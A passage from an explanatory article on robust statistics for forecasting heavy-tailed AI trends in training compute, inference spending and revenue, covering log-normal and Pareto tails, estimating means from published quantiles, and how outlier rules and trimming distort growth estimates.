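# Robust statistics for extrapolating heavy-tailed AI trends: training compute, inference spending and revenue

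## What a heavy tail is and where AI data have one

Robust statistics develops estimates that a few extreme or faulty observations cannot badly distort. It matters for forecasting artificial intelligence because several of the series that forecasters extrapolate are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large observations can make up much of the total. Human height is the usual contrast. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) point out in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* that an adult American man is about 180 cm tall and that even the rarest extremes differ from this by a factor of only about two. The average American city, town or village, however, had 8,226 people in the 2000 census, and this average is close to useless because a large part of the population lives in places hundreds of times bigger.

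The problem arises with three AI quantities. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model, and one observation is one model. Inference is running a finished model to answer requests. For inference spending, one observation is one user's bill over a fixed period, such as a month. For revenue, one observation is one firm's revenue over a year, or its run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The unit of observation is partly a choice. A company with 5,000 staff can appear in a billing table as one customer or as 5,000 users, and the two tables will have quite different tails.

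Training compute is concentrated in a few models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) used a database of notable models kept by the research group Epoch AI and found that about 90% of training compute in 2023 went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra. The number of models above 10^24 FLOP in the database rose from 8 to 19 that year, so at most eleven models can have shared the 90%. In 2020, a single model, OpenAI's GPT-3, accounted for about 46% of the year's total.

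### Means, medians and two kinds of tail

The mean is the total divided by the number of observations. The median is the value with half the observations below it. It is an example of a quantile, a value with a chosen share of the data below it. Nine tenths of the observations lie below the 0.9 quantile, or 90th percentile. Skewness measures lopsidedness. It is the average of the cubed deviations from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. A long right tail makes skewness positive, but in heavy-tailed data a single point can determine its value, so it is more useful as a warning that the data are lopsided than as a measure of how lopsided they are.

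Researchers in this field mostly use two families of distribution. A quantity is log-normal if its natural logarithm follows a normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Its median is e^μ, because taking logarithms preserves the order of the observations. Its mean is higher, at e^(μ+σ²/2), because equal distances on the log scale are larger in raw terms above the median than below it. For example, points one unit above and below μ on the log scale are 2.72 and 0.37 times the median, and their average is 1.54 times the median.

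Dividing the mean by the median gives e^(σ²/2), so the gap between them depends only on σ, the log spread. The gap grows quickly:

| Log spread σ | Mean ÷ median | Share of observations below the mean | Share of the total held by the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.13 | 60% | 3% |
| 1 | 1.65 | 69% | 9% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 84% | 37% |
| 3 | 90 | 93% | 75% |

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, plot a log-normal distribution with σ of about 2, in which 85% of observations fall below the mean and the median is only 13% of the mean. Choosing the mean over the median makes little difference at σ = 0.5, but at σ = 2 it changes the answer by a factor of seven.

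The second family is the Pareto distribution, the simplest power law. Above some minimum value, the chance that an observation exceeds x is (minimum/x)^α, where α is the tail index. Doubling x divides that chance by 2^α, however large x already is. If α is greater than 1, the mean is α/(α−1) times the minimum, while the median is 2^(1/α) times the minimum. Lowering α from 1.5 to 1.1 raises the median from 1.59 to 1.88 times the minimum, but it raises the mean from 3 to 11 times the minimum.

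At α of 2 or below the variance is infinite, and at 1 or below so is the mean. Any actual sample has an average, of course. An infinite mean implies that the average has no fixed value to settle on as the sample grows, and even somewhat above 1 it may settle too slowly to be of use. A log-normal has a finite mean and variance at every σ, however large. (Readers who go to the literature should watch the notation. Clauset and colleagues use α for the exponent of the density, which is one more than the tail index. Their typical range of 2 to 3 is therefore a tail index of 1 to 2, with a finite mean and an infinite variance.)

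### Why multiplicative growth gives skewed data

Log-normal data arise when things grow by percentages. Mitzenmacher, in *A Brief History of Generative Models for Power Law and Lognormal Distributions*, traces the idea to the economist Robert Gibrat around 1930, with precursors before that. Suppose that a quantity's size in each period is its previous size times a random factor, X_t = F_t × X_(t−1). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

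ln X_t = ln X_0 + ln F_1 + ln F_2 + … + ln F_t

By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent terms with finite variance approaches a normal distribution. So ln X_t is roughly normal and X_t is roughly log-normal, whatever distribution the factors have.

If 1,024 identical firms each start with revenue of $1 million, and a separate fair coin toss determines whether each firm's revenue doubles or halves every year, the expected median after ten years is still $1 million. The expected mean is $9.3 million (1.25^10 times the starting revenue), and about 83% of firms are below it. On average, one firm will have doubled its revenue every year by chance alone, reaching just over $1 billion, or about 11% of all the firms' combined revenue.

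AI firms and their customers plausibly grow in roughly this way. A developer plans the next training run as a multiple of the last one, and a firm with many customers finds it easier to win more. This is a reason to expect skewed spending and revenue, but σ has to be estimated from data.

Small changes to the process turn the log-normal into a power law. Mitzenmacher describes an example from the economist David Champernowne in which incomes halve with probability 2/3 and double with probability 1/3, but can never fall below a minimum. In the long run, the chance of an income of at least x is the minimum divided by x, which is a Pareto tail with α = 1. Without the minimum, the distribution is log-normal again. A population also has a Pareto tail if its members have been growing for random, exponentially distributed lengths of time, even though each age group is log-normal. AI firms differ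 a good deal in age, so we cannot tell from the growth argument alone whether their revenues have a log-normal or a Pareto tail.

### Slopes, growth factors and doubling times

Multiplicative growth is also why analysts fit trends to logarithms. On a raw scale, steady growth of 5× a year curves upward so steeply that the last few points determine any least-squares fit. On a log scale it is a straight line, and a model at twice the trend is as far above the line in 2026 as in 2018.

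Compute trends are usually given in orders of magnitude, or powers of ten. If log₁₀(compute) = a + b × year, compute grows by a factor of 10^b a year and doubles every log₁₀(2)/b ≈ 0.301/b years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives b = 0.7 for frontier language models since 2020, so their compute grows about 5× a year and doubles every 5.2 months. With natural logarithms, the growth factor is e^b and the doubling time is 0.693/b years. The choice of logarithm matters because reading a base-ten slope of 0.7 as a natural one turns 5× a year into 2×.

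Errors in a slope compound too. Slopes of 0.6 and 0.7 correspond to growth of about 4× and 5× a year, but over five years they produce growth of 1,000-fold and about 3,200-fold. Taleb and colleagues point out more generally that if the uncertainty about a growth rate follows an exponential distribution, which has a light tail, the uncertainty about the resulting level follows a power law.

An ordinary least-squares line through logged data tracks the average of the logs. For log-normal data, taking the exponential of that average to return to raw units gives the median, and the mean is higher by a factor of e^(σ²/2). If σ stays the same from year to year, the mean and median grow at the same rate, so the difference affects only the level. But if σ rose from 1.5 to 2 over the period, the mean would grow by an extra factor of 2.4, which the fitted line would not capture.

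### Telling a log-normal from a Pareto tail

The traditional test is to plot the share of observations above x against x on logarithmic axes and look for the straight line that a Pareto distribution produces. As Mitzenmacher shows, a log-normal distribution with a large σ can also look straight over several orders of magnitude, because the term that bends its curve has 2σ² in the denominator.

Clauset and colleagues use a statistical procedure to test for a power law instead of judging by eye. They first estimate where the power law begins and how steep it is. For each candidate minimum, they estimate the tail index as n divided by the sum of ln(x_i/minimum) over the n observations above it, and they pick the minimum that brings the fitted and observed distributions closest together. Next they generate many artificial samples from the fitted power law, refit each one, and count how many match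 their own fit worse than the real data match theirs. If one in ten or fewer do, they reject the power law. Passing this test shows only that a power law is possible, so they then compare it with rivals such as the log-normal. They use the log-likelihood ratio, which is the sum over the tail of each observation's log probability density under the fitted power law minus its log density under the rival. The sign shows which distribution fits better, and a significance test shows whether the sign could be due to chance.

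The procedure works on artificial data if the sample is large enough. With 100 observations or fewer, it could not reject the power law even for samples from a log-normal with σ = 2 or from an exponential distribution, which has no heavy tail. The paper then applied the procedure to 24 real data sets that someone had believed to follow a power law, including city sizes, book sales and war deaths. It did not reject the power law for 17 of them. But it ruled out the log-normal for only one, the sizes of web downloads, and the pure power law failed there too. The paper found the power law really convincing only for the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*.

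Small samples are part of the difficulty. The log-likelihood ratio grows in proportion to the number of observations and its random noise in proportion to the square root of that number, so the signal relative to noise is ten times weaker with 30 observations than with 3,000. Estimates of the tail index are also imprecise in small samples. The standard error is roughly the index divided by √n, where n is the number of tail observations, so an estimate of 1.5 from 30 tail observations has a 95% range of about 0.96 to 2.04. That range includes tails with an infinite mean as well as tails with a finite variance.

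Part of the difficulty in telling a power law from a log-normal would remain however large the sample. *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) notes that the power law is a limiting case of the log-normal cut off from below, reached as σ² grows without bound. Strictly, then, a test can reject log-normals far from that limit in favour of a power law, but not the whole log-normal family.

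When a log-normal and a Pareto tail fit the data equally well, the choice between them often makes no difference within the range of the data, but it can matter in a forecast, which goes outside that range. For example, a log-normal with a median of 1 and σ = 2 agrees exactly at the 90th and 99th percentiles with a Pareto tail whose index is about 1.1. But the value that one observation in 10,000 exceeds is four times as large under the Pareto tail, and the value that one in a million exceeds is 33 times as large. A sample of a few dozen firms or frontier models is too small to distinguish the two.

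Training compute may follow neither. Kumar and Manning decided against fitting a standard distribution because it was unclear which, if any, fitted. They observed that each tenfold band of model size gets about ten times as much compute in total as the band below it. This implies roughly equal numbers of models in each band, up to an abrupt stop at the largest. Such a distribution is flatter than a Pareto tail and, unlike one, has a ceiling. Some of the flatness may arise because the database leaves out many small models. Either way, a method that gives sensible answers only under one family is a risky choice for these data.

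### The typical unit, the total and the frontier

"The trend in training compute" can mean three different things, and a forecaster has to decide which one to forecast before choosing a statistic.

The first is the typical unit, meaning the ordinary model, user or firm, and the median is the natural statistic for it. The second is the total, which matters to a chip maker or a power company. Its statistic is the sum, or the mean times the number of units. The median can't replace the sum, because the largest observations hold most of the total but barely affect the median. The third is the frontier, meaning the largest unit or the few largest, such as the ten models with the most training compute so far. It calls for the maximum, a high quantile, or a trend fitted only to the top few.

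The three can grow at different speeds. Kumar and Manning found that the total compute in their data grew 6.3× a year between 2017 and 2023, and they cite growth of 4–5× a year in average model size over the past decade. The comparison is rough because the periods differ, but we would expect the total to grow faster than the average if developers also train more models each year. The frontier is the total times the largest model's share of it, which varies. That share was 46% in 2020 and 15% in 2022, when Google's Minerva was the largest model. If the total had grown at exactly 6.3× a year in between, the largest model would have grown by only 3.6× a year.

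The number of units also affects the frontier. If models were random draws from a log-normal with σ = 2, going from 100 models to 1,000 would raise the likely size of the largest about 4.6-fold without changing the median or the mean. Large training runs are deliberate investments rather than random draws, so the calculation is only a caution against treating a rising maximum as strong evidence that the typical model is getting bigger.

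The three targets also differ in how well anyone can measure them. To enter Epoch AI's database, a model must meet at least one test of notability, such as 1,000 citations, a million monthly users or a training cost above $1 million. Nearly every model close to the frontier passes. Kumar and Manning warn that the database misses more models the further they are from the frontier, so its median describes notable models and is probably well above the median of all models.

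## Medians, means and totals in inference spending

OpenAI publishes the median and the 90th percentile of its researchers' daily use of coding agents, which are programs built on a language model that write, run and fix code with little supervision. The two figures grew at quite different rates between August and October 2026, so they are a good example of how far the typical user's spending can diverge from the total.

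### What OpenAI's figures measure

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) puts the median researcher's use in mid-August at more than $600 a day and the 90th percentile at more than $7,000. A November update with the same title gives $2,400 and $23,000 for October, up 62% and 105% from September. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives September levels of $1,500 and $11,000. Dividing the October figures by 1.62 and 2.05 gives $1,480 and $11,220, so rounding introduces little error.

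OpenAI's figures cover most but not all agent use, and they count everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. This broad definition affects the median more than the mean. Under the log-normal fit described below, excluding the fifth of the organization that used agents least in October would have raised the median from $2,400 to about $3,750. The mean would have risen by only about a quarter, and the total would hardly have changed.

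OpenAI calculates these dollar figures by valuing the tokens its researchers' agents use (tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write) at API prices, the list prices it charges outside developers. Nobody actually paid these amounts, and list prices can be far higher than what users pay. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, Willison calculated that 30 days of personal use came to $2,180 at API prices, on subscriptions costing $200. Settings also affect the cost. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes a developer, Steinberger, whose 100 agents' usage came to $1.3 million in a month, and puts the optimised cost at about $300,000. A constant percentage markup cancels out when calculating a growth factor, but a switch to more expensive models or faster service still affects the result.

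### Inferring a mean from two quantiles

OpenAI does not give a mean. To estimate one we have to assume a distribution, and the log-normal is the obvious first choice. On the log scale, the 90th percentile (P90) of a log-normal lies 1.2816 standard deviations above the median (P50). So:

σ = ln(P90 ÷ P50) ÷ 1.2816

mean = P50 × e^(σ²/2)

In October the 90th percentile was 9.58 times the median. The natural logarithm of 9.58 is 2.26, so under a log-normal assumption σ is about 1.76 and the mean is 4.7 times the median, or roughly $11,400 a day. The same steps give the figures for the other two months. The last column is a lower bound that doesn't need the log-normal assumption.

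| 2026 | Median | 90th percentile | σ | Mean ÷ median | Implied mean | Lowest possible mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | $600 | $7,000 | 1.92 | 6.3 | $3,800 | $940 |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 | 1.55 | 3.3 | $5,000 | $1,700 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 | 1.76 | 4.7 | $11,400 | $3,260 |

The trend in the median can overestimate or underestimate growth in the total. From August to September the median grew 2.5× and the implied mean only 1.3×, but from September to October the median grew 1.6× and the implied mean 2.3×. A forecaster who knew August's mean and assumed it would grow as fast as the median would have predicted a mean of $9,400 for September, nearly twice the implied figure. The same method applied to September's mean would have predicted $8,000 for October, about 30% too low.

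How much of this is an artefact of the formula? Some of it, I suspect the reader will say, and rightly.

When σ is above 1.28, raising the median while keeping the 90th percentile fixed lowers the mean implied by the formula, because the narrower spread outweighs the higher centre. In October, a 10% higher median would cut the implied mean by 3%, while a 10% higher 90th percentile would raise it by 14%. In the fitted curves, the average of the top tenth is 4.0 times the 90th percentile in August, 2.8 times in September and 3.4 times in October, but OpenAI's data do not confirm these changes.

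Suppose instead that the top tenth's average stayed at a fixed multiple of the 90th percentile. The mean would then have grown by a factor between those of the median and the 90th percentile, which is 1.6× to 2.5× in the first interval and 1.6× to 2.1× in the second. The median would still have overstated growth in the first interval and understated it in the second, though by less. The direction of the two errors is therefore fairly certain, but their size depends on what is assumed about the top tenth.

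The mismatch in dates is a smaller problem. The August figure is for the middle of the month, while the later ones are for whole months. When use doubles monthly, a two-week error changes a growth factor by 1.4×, but it affects the median and the mean equally.

The table also qualifies OpenAI's remark that the heaviest users are pulling further ahead. The ratio of the 90th percentile to the median rose from 7.3 in September to 9.6 in October, but it had been 11.7 in August, so the gap narrowed over the two months as a whole. August's ratio would be below October's only if that month's median had exceeded $730, which OpenAI would hardly have described as "more than $600".

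### How low or high the mean could be

The lower bound takes one line of arithmetic. In October a tenth of researchers used at least $23,000 a day, and another 40% used at least $2,400. If the rest used nothing, the mean was:

0.1 × $23,000 + 0.4 × $2,400 = $3,260

Even this is 36% above the median. Press reports often confuse the mean with the median. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) correctly calls $2,400 the median in its text, but its introduction calls it the average cost per researcher. Multiplying $2,400 by the number of researchers would give a total at least a quarter too low. If the log-normal estimate is right, the actual total would be nearly five times as large.

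The two published quantiles set no upper bound on the mean. A Pareto tail that starts at the median can pass exactly through both October figures. One in five of the researchers above the median is above the 90th percentile, which is 9.58 times the median, so the tail index has to be ln 5 ÷ ln 9.58, or 0.71. That is low enough for an infinite mean, as are the August and September values of 0.66 and 0.81. OpenAI's actual mean is finite, but the October quantiles fit a mean of $11,400 and an infinite mean equally well.

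They leave out the top 1%. Under the log-normal, one researcher in a hundred would have used more than $145,000 a day in October, and that hundredth would have accounted for 29% of the total. This looks high. Steinberger's $1.3 million a month, about $43,000 a day, made news as an extreme case, yet the log-normal puts one OpenAI researcher in twenty above it. If nobody could use more than $43,000 a day, the implied mean would fall from $11,400 to about $7,300. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that users at the 99th percentile ran more than 60 hours of agent time a day by June 2026, but converting those hours into dollars requires knowing which models the agents ran. Publishing the total alongside the quantiles would remove the need to guess.

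Agent running time is a partial check on these growth rates, since it doesn't measure spending directly. OpenAI reported that in mid-August its research organization ran 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) gives 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day for October. Assuming a five-day working week, the August figure is about 2.2 per calendar day, so running time per person grew about 2.6× if the October figure is also an average. Over the same period, median spending grew 4× and the implied mean grew 3×, so the growth in running time is closer to that of the implied mean.

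*State of AI coding spend* provides another data set, with a known total to test the log-normal estimate against. It covers 800 developers who submitted their own usage, worth $2.3 million at API prices. About half used $1,000 a month or more, and about 73% used more than $400. The 27th percentile of a log-normal is 0.613 standard deviations below the median on a log scale, so σ is ln 2.5 ÷ 0.613, or about 1.5, and the implied mean is about $3,060 a month. Dividing the total by 800 gives $2,875 per developer. The agreement is encouraging but partly lucky, since the total covers submission periods of varying length while the quantiles are monthly rates. Developers who volunteer their usage are also unlikely to be typical.

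### Splitting the growth of a total

A total can always be written as a product:

total = number of users × median × (mean ÷ median)

Multiplying the growth factors of the three parts gives the growth factor of the total. For OpenAI's researchers, the implied mean grew 2.5 × 0.53 = 1.3× in the first interval and 1.6 × 1.41 = 2.3× in the second. Over both intervals, it grew 4.0 × 0.75 = 3.0×. If the number of researchers had also risen by 5%, the total would have grown about 3.2×.

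The split helps forecasters because each part has a different limit. The number of users cannot exceed the number of people with a use for the product. The median depends on how much work an ordinary user can find for agents. The ratio of mean to median can rise only if spending becomes more unequal. To double October's ratio, σ would have to rise from 1.76 to 2.12, which would put the 90th percentile at 15 times the median. A forecaster who extrapolates the total as a single line assumes, usually without noticing, that some combination of these will grow fast enough to continue the trend.

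The ratio of mean to median probably rose as people moved from chatbots to agents. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) found that workers at the 95th percentile sent six times as many messages as the median worker. A log-normal distribution with that spread has a σ of 1.09 and a mean 1.8 times its median, compared with 4.7 times for the researchers' agent use in October. This is a loose comparison, since it uses messages rather than dollars and compares OpenAI's customers with its researchers. A plausible reason for the difference is that typing speed limits how many messages a person can send, whereas one person can run many agents at once. iXBT reports that by mid-October more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers had run at least four agents simultaneously, and more than a tenth had run at least 16.

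Growth in the number of large customers is harder to split between new customers and higher spending by existing ones. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark* quotes Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, as saying that the number of its business customers spending over $1 million a year rose from 500 in February 2026 to more than 1,000 within two months. This count rises both when Anthropic wins new large customers and when existing customers' bills grow past the fixed threshold. If spending has a Pareto tail index of 1.1, multiplying every customer's spending by 1.9 would double the count with no new customers.

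### Spending at other companies

OpenAI's researchers get agents cheaply and know them unusually well, so their spending may be a poor guide to other people's. Jellyfish, which sells analytics for software teams rather than AI models, has figures for a wider set of companies. At a typical company, the median user's cost rose 16× in ten months, from about $5 to $81 a month. At companies at the 75th percentile, it rose 17×, from $10 to $170.

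Here the median and the 75th percentile moved together, so the median trend would also have described the upper-middle companies well. It may not have described the total, because the 75th percentile is far from the top. Jellyfish describes costs as having a "runaway tail", with the first users spending more on tokens in a month than a junior developer earns by March 2026. Each company also counts equally, whether it has ten developers or ten thousand. The chart's caption calls the quantity "cost per user", which would ordinarily be an average, but the text refers to the median user, and the two could differ several-fold within a company.

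*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that customers' combined payments to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from a run rate of $30 billion to $105 billion between January and August 2026. That is a pace of about 5× in ten months, well below 16×. The periods and the customers differ, but a median that starts at $5 has a lot of room to catch up.

### Doubling monthly and quadrupling yearly

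In October 2026, Edelman and Emberson reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use, valued at API prices, had recently been doubling roughly every month. They used breakpoint fits, which let the slope of a trend line change at one or more dates. The chart of daily use that OpenAI had published by then showed the median researcher, so the finding most likely describes median use rather than total spending.

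As Willison (2026) describes that chart, the median was near zero in February, about $50 in April and $150 in June, then flat into July, and about $600 by late August, which is far from a smooth exponential. Still, the monthly doubling held up afterwards. The median rose from $600 to $2,400 in two months, which is two doublings, while the implied mean doubled about 1.6 times.

The trend cannot last long. If a research organization had 1,000 people, a round number chosen for illustration, and each used $11,400 a day at list prices, their use would be worth $4.1 billion a year. Four more doublings would bring it to $66 billion. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites testimony from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on all its compute in 2026. List prices exceed OpenAI's own costs, but even if they were five times as high,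 the trend could continue for only about two months longer.

Company totals have grown much more slowly. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that compute spending is growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× a year at OpenAI, or doubling about every 6 and 7.5 months respectively. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. These figures are company-wide totals, so there is no need to choose between a median and a mean. But they include research and training as well as inference, and inference's share can change. If inference had gone from 30% to 50% of a company's compute spending in a year when the total tripled, inference spending would have grown 5×.

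Comparing Anthropic's inference spending with OpenAI's also takes some care. Both companies sell their models through cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Anthropic pays for the compute behind those sales, whereas OpenAI, at least before 2026, did not. Anthropic's bill therefore includes some inference that OpenAI's would leave out.

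### When the median is enough

The median is a stable measure of ordinary adoption. It does not change if one researcher leaves a hundred agents running over a weekend. It is also easier than the mean to estimate from a sample. With October's σ, a random sample of 100 users would give a standard error of about 22% for the median and 46% for the mean.

The median can be less stable for new products because it can jump when the share of people using a product passes 50%. If 40% of staff use agents at $1,000 a month each and the rest do not use them, the median is zero. When the share reaches 60%, the median is $1,000, although the total has grown only 1.5×. This effect may explain part of the steep early growth at OpenAI and in Jellyfish's companies.

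Budgets and chip purchases depend on the total. Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months and then capped what its staff could use, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens every day*. Such a cap can cut the total sharply without affecting the typical user. On the log-normal fit for October, a limit of $10,000 a day per researcher would reduce OpenAI's mean from $11,400 to about $4,000 and leave the median at $2,400.

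## What outlier rules and trimming do to skewed data

Analysts often remove or cap the largest values in a dataset because a few look too large to trust or because one dominates the average. An outlier rule is a fixed test for deciding which observations to drop. Trimming drops a set share of the data from the ends. Winsorizing keeps every observation but replaces the extreme ones with the nearest value inside the cut. The common versions treat high and low values alike, which suits data that follow a bell curve. On spending, compute or revenue, they cut mostly or entirely from the top, where most of the total is.

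### How the common rules work

The z-score of an observation is its distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations:

z = (x − mean) ÷ standard deviation

A common rule drops every value with a z-score above 3 or below −3, which makes sense if the data are symmetric around the mean. Log-normal data with a median of 1 and σ = 1 have a mean of 1.65 and a standard deviation of 2.16, so the rule's lower limit is −4.8. Spending and training compute can't be negative, so the rule can only remove high values.

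The z-score has another flaw, which affects even data that aren't skewed. A very large value inflates the standard deviation used to calculate its own z-score, an effect statisticians call masking. *How to Detect and Handle Outliers* (Iglewicz and Hoaglin, 1993) gives an example with ten numbers. Eight lie between 2.1 and 2.6, and the other two, 8.2 and 8.3, have z-scores of only 1.87 and 1.91. No z-score in a sample of n observations can exceed (n − 1) ÷ √n, which is 2.85 for ten observations, so a cutoff of 3 cannot remove anything from a sample that small.

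The statistician John Tukey's box-plot rule uses quartiles, the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the data (Q1 and Q3). The distance between them is the interquartile range, or IQR. The rule drops anything outside two fences:

lower fence = Q1 − 1.5 × IQR

upper fence = Q3 + 1.5 × IQR

The two fences are equally far from their nearest quartiles, and each excludes about 0.35% of observations in normal data. Even so, Iglewicz and Hoaglin report that 23% of normal samples of 20 and 52% of normal samples of 100 contain at least one flagged value. They therefore treat a flag as a reason to investigate a value, not to delete it.

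On raw log-normal data the rule removes far more. With a median of 1 and σ = 1, the quartiles are e^(−0.6745) = 0.51 and e^0.6745 = 1.96, so the fences are at −1.67 and 4.14. The natural logarithm of 4.14 is 1.42, and 7.8% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.42 standard deviations above its centre. The rule therefore drops 7.8% of the observations, all of them high. Their share of the total is Φ(σ − (ln x)/σ), where x is the upper fence and Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z. Here that is Φ(−0.42), or 34%. At σ = 2 the upper fence is 9.24, and the rule drops 13% of the observations, which account for 81% of the total.

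A third rule replaces the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the MAD, the median absolute deviation. To find the MAD, take each observation's distance from the median, ignoring its sign, and then take the median of those distances. The modified z-score is:

M = 0.6745 × (x − median) ÷ MAD

The factor 0.6745 puts M on the same scale as an ordinary z-score when the data are normal. Iglewicz and Hoaglin suggest investigating values with M above 3.5 or below −3.5. In their ten numbers, the two odd values have M of 25.9 and 26.3, so neither is masked. The rule avoids masking because it has a high breakdown point, which is the share of the data that someone could corrupt before the estimate could take any value at all. The breakdown point is close to 50% for the median and the MAD, and zero for the mean and standard deviation.

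This resistance is a disadvantage on skewed data. If a quantity cannot be negative, every observation in the lower half lies between zero and the median, so the MAD can't exceed the median. The cutoff is therefore at most 6.2 times the median (1 + 3.5 ÷ 0.6745), however widely the data spread. At σ = 1 the rule drops 7.9% of log-normal observations, about as many as Tukey's rule does. At σ = 2 it drops 19%, and those observations account for 87% of the total.

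Equal-share trimming removes the same number of observations from each end of the data. Removing none gives the ordinary mean, and removing half from each end leaves the median, so a trimmed mean of skewed data falls between the two. A log-normal with σ = 1 and a median of 1.00 has a mean of 1.65. Its top tenth holds 39% of the total and its bottom tenth about 1%. Dropping both leaves 60% of the total spread over 80% of the observations, so the trimmed mean is 0.60 ÷ 0.80 × 1.65 = 1.24. Winsorizing instead replaces the bottom tenth with the 10th percentile, 0.28, and the top tenth with the 90th, 3.60, which gives a mean of 1.38.

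The table shows each method's results on large log-normal samples with a median of 1. The last column gives the growth an analyst would report if σ rose from 1 to 2.

| Method | Mean at σ = 1 | Mean at σ = 2 | Apparent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 1.65 | 7.39 | 4.5× |
| z-score beyond ±3 | 1.45 | 5.31 | 3.7× |
| Winsorize 10% at each end | 1.38 | 3.05 | 2.2× |
| Trim 10% at each end | 1.24 | 2.18 | 1.8× |
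| Tukey's fences | 1.19 | 1.60 | 1.35× |
| MAD rule | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.0× |

### When a cut changes the growth rate

If σ stays constant, applying one of these rules separately to each year still gives the right growth rate, even though the level is wrong. Doubling every observation also doubles the quartiles, the fences and the standard deviation, so the rule drops the same observations. At σ = 1, the Tukey-cut mean is 72% of the true mean every year, and this constant percentage error cancels when one year's mean is divided by another's.

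The error no longer cancels when σ changes. If σ rises from 1 to 2 and the median stays fixed, the true mean grows by a factor of e^1.5, about 4.5, because the largest observations become much larger relative to the rest. The mean after the Tukey cut grows by a factor of only 1.35 because the fence removes most of that growth, and the MAD rule removes all of it.

The σ fitted to OpenAI researchers' spending fell and then partly recovered between August and October 2026. In October, Tukey's upper fence would have been about $18,600 a day and would have excluded 12% of the researchers and 73% of the spending. An analyst who applied Tukey's rule would have reported growth of 2.2× from August to September and 1.7× from September to October, and would have concluded that growth was slowing. The fitted mean grew 1.3× and then 2.3×, so growth was speeding up.

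Trimming skewed data can also bias measures of inflation. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas sorts the monthly price changes in 178 categories of consumer spending, trims both ends and averages the rest, because the ordinary average is a very noisy guide to the typical price change when the tails are fat. But the Cleveland Fed's *Adjusting Median and Trimmed-Mean Inflation Rates for Bias Based on Skewness* found that the bias in medians and trimmed means varies over time with the skewness of price changes, which went from negative before the pandemic to positive during it.

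In a more recent case, Dallas Fed economists Atkinson, Dolmas and Zarutskie (2026) examined a widening gap between ordinary and trimmed inflation in *Skewness warrants caution as Trimmed Mean PCE inflation eases*. Trimmed inflation was easing, but the gap grew by 0.7 percentage points in the year to February 2026. The economists attributed 0.6 points of that to core goods, where large price increases had become more common and price cuts rarer. They consider tariffs a likely cause.

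A z-score cutoff can also bias estimated growth when the number of observations changes, even if σ is constant. Among the 8 models above 10^24 FLOP in Epoch AI's database at the start of 2023, the largest possible z-score is 2.47. Among the 19 at the end of that year, it is 4.13. A cutoff of 3 could not have removed any models from the first group but could have removed the largest models from the second, which would have made growth look slower than it was.

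### Growth mistaken for an outlier

So far each rule has compared observations from the same period. Applied to a whole time series, it also mistakes growth for error. Consider seven years of steady 5× growth:

1, 5, 25, 125, 625, 3,125, 15,625

The quartile fence rule deletes the newest year. Iglewicz and Hoaglin use Tukey's quartiles, which for seven values lie halfway between the second and third values from each end. That makes Q1 15, Q3 1,875 and the upper fence 1,875 + 1.5 × 1,860 = 4,665. Quartile conventions differ in small samples, but using the second value from each end raises the fence to 7,805, and the rule still deletes the newest year. The MAD rule deletes the last two years. The z-score rule deletes nothing, but only because no z-score among seven values can exceed 2.27.

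Deleting the last point doesn't change the slope in this example, because the other six lie exactly on the same line. It does harm when the trend is changing. The fence depends on the earlier years, so it stays at 4,665 whatever the last value is. If growth had sped up to 20× or slowed to 2× in the final year, the rule would have deleted the evidence of that change. It keeps the newest year only if growth falls below about 1.5×. The rule can delete more years from a longer series. With eleven years of 5× growth, it deletes the last two.

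The remedy is to fit the trend first and apply the rule to the residuals, the vertical distances between the logged data and the line:

residual = ln x − (a + b × year)

In the example all seven residuals are zero, so no rule would flag anything. A residual measures how unusual a model or firm is for its date, which is what an analyst who suspects an error wants to know.

Residuals from a least-squares line understate how far off a bad point is, because the point pulls the line towards itself. With seven equally spaced years, a final value that is off by one unit on the log scale leaves a residual of only 0.54, because it shifts the line by 0.46 in that year. It is better to take residuals from a robust regression line, which one point can't move far.

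### Why cutting pooled levels flattens a slope

Analysts with many observations a year sometimes pool all the years and drop the highest and lowest values. In a growing series, the lowest values come mostly from the early years and the highest from the late ones, so dropping them raises the start of the trend and lowers its end.

Bollinger and Chandra (2004), in *Iatrogenic Specification Error*, borrow the medical word for harm that a treatment causes, and give a formula for the damage, which they take from the economist Arthur Goldberger:

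slope after the cut = true slope × θ ÷ (1 − (1 − θ) × R²)

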